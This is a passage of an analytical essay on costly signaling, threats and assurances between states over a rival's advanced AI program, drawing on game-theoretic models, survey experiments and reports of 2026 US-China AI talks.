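In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argues that there are two kinds of costly signal besides Fearon's sunk costs and hand-tying costs. He classifies signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The sender bears a sunk cost now whatever happens, and a hand-tying cost later if it backs down. Quek adds *installment costs*, which the sender bears later whatever happens, and *reducible costs*, which it bears now but partly recovers if it carries out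 the threat.

Stationing American nuclear weapons in Europe involves installment costs, which the sender pays over time. Quek reports that the specialized facilities for the weapons cost $384 million to build, and he estimates that one base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. A rival may discount such a commitment because the sender could stop paying.

Kennedy's preparations during the Cuban missile crisis are an example of reducible costs. When he announced the blockade, he also said the United States was evacuating military families from its base at Guantanamo Bay. The evacuation would hardly help win a battle, but it would reduce American losses if war came. Soviet intelligence later reported that American hospitals had received orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev saw this report shortly before he proposed a settlement on October 26. Quek treats the report as one of three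 important pieces of intelligence Khrushchev received at that point, so it may not have been decisive.

In the strike example, a threatener could pay 6 of the strike's 8 points in advance, perhaps by building shelters or buying equipment that it would need only for a war. Striking would then cost only 2 more. At that point, even a threatener that valued stopping the program at 3 would strike, but it would not have paid the 6 in the first place. The payment therefore gives the developer two reasons to believe the threat, because it screens out bluffers and makes a strike cheaper.

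Governments seem rarely to spend money only to show resolve. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples of sunk-cost signals in the main international relations literature and found almost no clear cases. They think states would rather improve their chances of winning or pay some of the costs of war early. The pure sunk-cost signal is therefore useful mainly for explaining why costs matter. A developer trying to read a real threatener will usually see signals that mix sunk costs with these other effects.

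### How people read costly signals

The models assume that a threatener chooses signals carefully and that its rival draws the right conclusion. Quek (2016) tested both assumptions in three experiments, reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* He randomly assigned players high or low resolve and let them pay to support a threat. Players with high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to give way when the sender had paid.

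According to his later paper, players took part online or in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with money at stake. The signal cost 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which in theory was enough to separate resolved senders from bluffers. Receivers should therefore have been convinced when a sender paid for it, but they ignored the payment. Yet 51% of the online players who received a threat that had cost nothing gave way to it, as did 56% of those at MIT, although the simple models treat such threats as worthless.

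One explanation is that the payment was too small for people to notice. Quek examined this in experiments for his 2020 paper with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They read about two countries disputing territory, one of which threatened war unless the other withdrew. Each person saw one kind of signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

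| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Hand-tying | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost. The average ratings were slightly lower, though chance could explain the difference. A high sunk cost or a high penalty for backing down made the threat more believable, but the evidence for installment costs was weak. Only reducible costs had a clear effect at both levels, perhaps because people could easily see why a country would want to recover its costs.

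Average ratings for the four no-cost versions of the threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have influenced people. This makes comparisons between kinds of signal less reliable than comparisons within a row. The participants were also ordinary Americans reading about unnamed countries and abstract costs, while a real government would have intelligence reports and a long history with its rival.

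Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, studied similar questions in a survey experiment with decision-makers from the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and compared the results with those from the public. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a country seem more resolved, to leaders and the public alike. But the leaders varied a good deal in how believable they found the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. A threatener would therefore need to know who is making the decisions in the developer's government, since the same signal might convince one official but not another.

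People apparently understand that a leader loses support at home by backing down from a threat. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about an imaginary country that objected to an American military base in a neighboring state. In some versions, the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In others, he made no threat. The empty threat lowered by 28.6 percentage points the share of participants who thought the country's people would approve of their leader.

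The public threat itself also increased the share of Americans in the experiment who thought an attack was likely, by 21.8 percentage points if the country was a democracy and 23.7 points if it was a dictatorship. The difference was too small to be meaningful, although many theorists had expected democracies to make more believable threats because voters can remove a leader who backs down.

The experiment does not show that people believed the threat because they expected the leader to suffer politically for backing down. They may have taken him at his word, as many of Quek's players did. The historical evidence for audience costs is also thin. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Takei and colleagues note that, according to historical research, Khrushchev gave little weight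 to Kennedy's domestic politics in 1962, although Kennedy had announced the blockade on television.

People respond to costly signals roughly as the models assume when the cost is large, but they judge signals less carefully than the models require. They may overlook a small cost that should have been enough to convince them, and give some credit to a threat that costs nothing and should have had none. A threatener that chose the least costly signal the theory allows might not be understood. A developer faces the same risk if it tries to signal restraint. In a survey experiment with Americans, *Quick on the Draw* found that people saw the mobilization of even a small part of a foreign army as a sign of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of a large part as a sign of goodwill.

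## Which signals and assurances fit a threat against an AI program

A threatener that intends to follow through would want a signal too burdensome for a bluffer to send. The developer must also be able to see the signal, and misreading it shouldn't start a war. Each of the main candidates has difficulty meeting at least one of these requirements.

| Signal | Too expensive for a bluffer? | Visible to the developer? | Danger if misread |
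|---|---|---|---|
| Public threshold | Only if backing down carries a large penalty | The announcement is, but the penalty is hard to judge | The threatener may have to carry out a threat it regrets |
| Military deployments and exercises | Partly | Mostly | High, because they look like preparations for a surprise attack |
| Spending on monitoring | No | Rarely | Moderate, because it looks like a search for targets |
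| Limited first attack | Only if the threatener admits to it | Only if the developer recognizes it | High, because the developer may retaliate |
| Limits on the threatener's own AI | Yes for a close competitor, no for a state far behind | Only with inspections | Low |

### Public thresholds

A government could make backing down humiliating by publicly stating which AI advance would lead it to attack and asking its legislature to endorse the threat. In the earlier signaling example, a bluffing threatener would carry out its threat only if it would lose more than 5 points by backing down. The developer can hear the announcement but has to guess how large that loss would be.

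The penalty for backing down is hardest to believe when the threatened strike is a covert cyberattack. Voters can't punish a leader for failing to order an attack they would never have heard about, and a leader who did nothing can hint that he acted in secret. Everyone would notice if a threatened missile strike never came, but that is also the attack a leader would least want to be forced to order.

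Leaders may not want to commit themselves at all. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that specific and rigid threats of retaliation tend not to appeal to leaders who value flexibility. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want states to communicate clear escalation ladders, which set out how a state would respond as a rival's provocations grew.

### Military preparations and monitoring

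A developer can usually see a rival's deployments and exercises, but it may not know whether they concern its AI program. Mueller points out that the United States already spends enormous sums on being able to fight China, for reasons unrelated to AI. Beijing would therefore learn little from an American missile exercise about how Washington views Chinese data centers. The rival could rehearse attacks on AI targets specifically, but the developer might then expect a surprise attack and strike first.

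The threatener could protect its own data centers against retaliation, which would be less provocative. Like the shelters in the earlier example, this would reduce the harm it would suffer after a strike and so make its threat more believable. But any state with valuable data centers has reason to protect them, so the developer might see this as only ordinary caution.

Spending on monitoring is even weaker evidence of resolve. CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds, which would be useful whether or not it meant to attack. A state that threatened an attack but only wanted to copy its rival's models would need much of the same intelligence.

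Monitoring can still deter a developer that hopes to go unnoticed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the threatener is resolved, and a resolved threatener strikes in response to half of the steps it sees. If it sees 40% of them, each step carries a 6% risk of a strike. If better monitoring lets it see 90%, the risk rises to 13.5%. A developer willing to accept a risk of up to 10% would go ahead in the first case and stop in the second, provided it knew how good the monitoring was.

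### A limited first attack

Like Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney thinks early sabotage could show the developer where the red lines are, and he adds that it would leave time to negotiate before a larger war. How much the developer learns depends on what the threatener risked. In the signaling example, a bluffer would accept an expected loss of up to 3 points to stop the program. It would be willing to attack anonymously at an expected loss of 1, but not to attack openly if the likely retaliation raised the expected loss to 4. Unfortunately, the chance to stay anonymous is one of the main attractions of sabotage.

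The threatener could admit responsibility in private, so the developer's leaders would face less public pressure to retaliate. Better methods of tracing attacks would also help the developer recognize the warning.

### Limits on the threatener's own AI

A state that fears losing control of advanced AI has a reason to give up some of its own progress, while one that only wants to hold back a competitor would rather keep developing. A threatener that limits its own program therefore gives the developer some evidence that it fears the technology itself. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown. If China sabotaged American programs while expanding its own, he expects the United States would escalate.

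A sacrifice is good evidence that a threat is sincere only if it is larger than a bluffer would accept. Suppose a cap on training runs would make a state near the lead lose 5 points and a state far behind lose 1. If a bluffer would accept a loss of up to 3, the developer can believe the first state but not the second. The weaker state may even lose nothing. If it only has enough chips for a training run of 30 units, a cap of 100 slows down the leader without affecting it, while a cap of 20 would restrict it immediately.

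An offer to accept limits if the developer does the same is also weaker evidence than a limit the threatener adopts alone, because the threatener gives up nothing if the developer refuses. But a state that limited itself alone could fall further behind, become more afraid of the developer, and have less to lose from a fight. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for greater damage to its rival's.

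Even a limit that requires real sacrifice doesn't prove that the threatener would fight, since a government can fear AI but fear nuclear war more. The limit is evidence only that the threatener takes advanced AI seriously.

### Capabilities that work only in secret

The threatener's most effective means of stopping a program may be a covert capability. The developer has no reason to fear it while it stays secret, but may find a defense once the threatener reveals it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a study of military secrets in peacetime competition, Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a state has more reason to reveal a capability if it has others that could do the same job, and if its rival would struggle to counter the one it reveals.

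Suppose a threatener gains 12 points if a program stops, loses 8 by striking, and has a secret capability with a 90% chance of making the strike work. A developer that doesn't know about the capability continues, and the threatener strikes for an average gain of 0.9 × 12 − 8 = 2.8. If the threatener reveals the capability first, the developer may stop, which gives the threatener 12. Otherwise the developer fixes the weakness and continues, and the threatener gets nothing. Revealing the capability is better for the threatener if the chance of a fix is below about 77%.

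A threatener with a second capability that works just as well loses nothing by revealing the first, because it can still expect 2.8 from a strike even if the developer fixes the weakness that the first one exploits.

Disclosing a capability is less attractive in practice than it looks from these numbers. The developer may find other weaknesses while fixing the one that was disclosed. It may also accept that the capability works and still doubt that the threatener would use it. A vague claim to have secret capabilities would protect those capabilities, but a state with none could make the same claim.

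Showing a rival a weapon to make a threat credible can stop the weapon from working. Because missiles still work after a rival has seen them, this problem mainly affects covert cyberattacks, which the rival already had the most reason to think might fail.

### Why stopping has to be safe

A developer that believes the threat may still refuse to stop. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that coercion can fail because the target expects punishment whether or not it complies. The coercing state therefore has to make both its threat and its promise of restraint believable. Pauly describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which steps that make the threat more believable can make the promise less so.

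In the earlier yes-or-no choice, the developer gained 10 points if it advanced unpunished and lost 40 if it was struck. If it still faced a 25% chance of being struck after stopping, it would lose 10 points on average by stopping. This equals the 10-point loss from stopping considered earlier, so it would also double the risk the developer would accept to advance. If a strike is equally likely whether it advances or stops, the developer should always advance.

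A stronger threat can make the developer less willing to stop. Suppose the developer expects a 30% chance of a strike if it advances and none if it stops, so it stops. The threatener then moves bombers within range to make its threat more convincing. The developer now puts the chance of a strike at 50% if it advances, but also at 40% if it stops. Advancing is now worth −15 on average and stopping −16, so it advances.

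Iran's leaders may have faced a similar choice before February 2026, if they thought that concessions would also endanger their regime.

A threatener could make stopping more attractive by objecting only to a particular project and offering benefits in return for restraint. Mueller thinks such offers tend to work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well. By that reasoning, a yearly supply of advanced chips would work better than a single payment. Limits on the threatener's own AI would also help, because a developer that stopped would have less reason to fear being overtaken.

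### Games about a developer's promise of restraint

The threatener needs reassurance as well. If it could trust the developer not to use advanced AI against it, it would have much less reason to strike. Patell and Guest examine how the United States, as the developer, could make a promise of restraint believable. By restraint they mean only that the developer would not threaten another country's survival, so it could still build powerful AI and compete in other ways.

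In these models, the developer tries to show that it would not exploit its power, whereas in the models in Fearon's 1997 article a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. The developer is either restrained or aggressive, and the threatener knows only how likely each type is.

1. The developer chooses a signal.
2. The threatener sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
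3. If there is no war, the developer gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it to dominate the threatener.

Each side loses c in a war. If the developer dominates, the threatener loses VB, which is larger than c. An aggressive developer gains VD from domination, and a restrained one gains nothing. If the developer holds back, both sides get 0.

Suppose c is 20, VB is 100 and VD is 50. Without a signal, the threatener will attack if it thinks the developer is more than 20% likely to be aggressive, because a 20% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a war. Patell and Guest examine the four kinds of costly signal that Quek described, with these results for the example:

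| Kind of signal | When the developer pays | Can it reassure the threatener? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it dominates the threatener | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by holding back | Yes, if the cost is at least 50 |

A restrained developer would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, because avoiding the war saves it 20 and lets it gain another 50 by dominating the threatener later. It can therefore imitate any signal that a restrained developer would be willing to send. Sunk costs could work for threats to strike, by contrast, because a resolved threatener had more to gain from being believed than a bluffer did.

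A large enough penalty or deposit works differently, by making domination unprofitable even for an aggressive developer. Both types of developer therefore accept it, and the threatener doesn't need to know which type it faces.

Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive developer is strongly averse to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival might catch up. If holding back would lower its payoff by more than 20 and breaking its promise would lower it by at least 70, the developer would rather face a war now than make the promise. Its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive, and the threatener would attack.

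They doubt that a real penalty would be large enough. A state with overwhelming power might gain far more from domination than it could lose by breaking a promise, and other countries might be unable to punish it. American voters might not object to their government breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A deposit that looks enormous today might seem trivial after years of AI-driven growth.

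Leaders can also change, or become more ambitious as their power grows. In Patell and Guest's calculation, the threatener will wait only if the chance that a restrained developer turns aggressive is at most c/VB, or 20% in the example. The calculation assumes that the newly aggressive leaders would ignore the penalty. A penalty of 50 would still hold back leaders who valued domination at 50, but not leaders who valued it at 80.

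The games pessimistically assume that the developer is certain to gain overwhelming power. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone such power, a 60% chance that the developer would get it first if so, and an 80% chance that the developer would then use it for domination. The combined chance is 24%, enough to make the threatener attack. If reassurance lowered only the last figure, from 80% to 60%, the combined chance would fall to 18% and the threatener would wait, even though it would still think the developer more likely than not to abuse such power.

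### What a restrained developer could do

Patell and Guest propose combining several measures because they think any single one would probably be inadequate. Regular diplomacy would let the developer repeat its assurances as leaders change and find out whether its rivals believe them.

The developer could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that describe how it wants its AI systems to behave. Delaney suggests the specifications could require an AI to block attempts to build a successor without the same safeguard, but he thinks the United States may be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint.

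A rival would have trouble checking such a promise. It would need to know that the AI systems it had heard about would refuse to help dominate it, and that no secret ones existed. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Even an AI that never directly helped with an attack could contribute to ordinary research that led to new weapons.

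The American government could also change how it makes decisions, by appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over war and covert action. The wording of any new law would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack with AI-derived weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

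Congress could also insist on knowing more about secret weapons developed with AI. But Patell and Guest warn that new rules for such weapons could lead a rival to think the weapons were already on the way, and so provoke the attack the rules were meant to prevent.

Their most ambitious proposals would make domination physically difficult or automatically expensive:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. It might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its main target at the same time.
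- It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack or shut down if they enter a rival's airspace. This would reassure a rival only if the United States had few other weapons that it could use instead.
- It could install systems that disable some of its own military data centers if it attacks first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, with United Nations sanctions returning automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a rival might fake the evidence that sets off the shutdown.

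Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today. The measures it could adopt soon are the easiest for a determined government to reverse, while those closest to the large deposit in the models would require it to give up control over part of its military power.

### Leaving a program open to attack

A developer could reassure its rivals more simply by leaving its program vulnerable. They could then wait, knowing they could still stop the program if it became dangerous. Mueller lists this as a possible form of reassurance but warns that a state can't maximize both protection and vulnerability. The more a state protects its program from attack, the less it can reassure a rival that relies on being able to attack it.

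Vulnerability also reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. Mueller thinks this would be hard to arrange in the United States, because the AI industry is large and has many duplicate facilities. Private companies own most of it, and they would have to agree to leave their property exposed.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build AI facilities far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. An attack would then kill fewer people, and a rival would be less likely to attack by mistake. Delaney adds that a government which prefers mutual sabotage to a race could forgo the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch its programs and stop them without missiles. But weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

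A developer that wanted to discourage attacks could build near civilians. Mueller notes that a state can make retaliation for an attack more believable by putting likely targets near them. A rival might therefore try to infer a developer's intentions from where it builds, but companies often choose sites for cheap land and electricity.

Some measures avoid much of this conflict. Mueller thinks better tracing of attacks and many ways of making an AI industry more resilient protect a developer without giving it new means to attack. However, even backup data centers might alarm a threatener that relied on sabotage as its last defense, because they would make the program harder to stop.

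### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would have to negotiate any agreement on such assurances, and they have only recently started talking about AI again. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that at the May 2026 Beijing summit, where Trump and Xi called for a channel for AI talks, their delegations discussed a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The protocol addressed a danger from third parties rather than from either government.

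China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month Xi visited the United States, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

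The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

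Trump and Xi agreed at their November 19 meeting in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not go into how to define it. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Public reports do not make clear whether the November round of the dialogue was separate from the summit.

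A direct channel could prevent some misunderstandings. China's 1950 warning, for example, went through India and may have changed on the way. With a channel for AI issues, a threatener could ask about a suspicious training run before acting on a false report, and a developer could explain an accident before its rival mistook it for something worse.

The talks may also help each side see the other's progress more clearly. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials think the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight could prevent a false alarm, but knowing a rival's vulnerabilities also helps in planning a strike.

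Public information about the channel does not cover what either country would use force to stop, or what it would promise a rival that held back. If a government used the channel to threaten a strike, it would give up nothing by sending the message, so the developer would have as much reason to doubt the threat as before. The agreement to involve humans in military decisions may make an automated attack less likely, but people could still order one.
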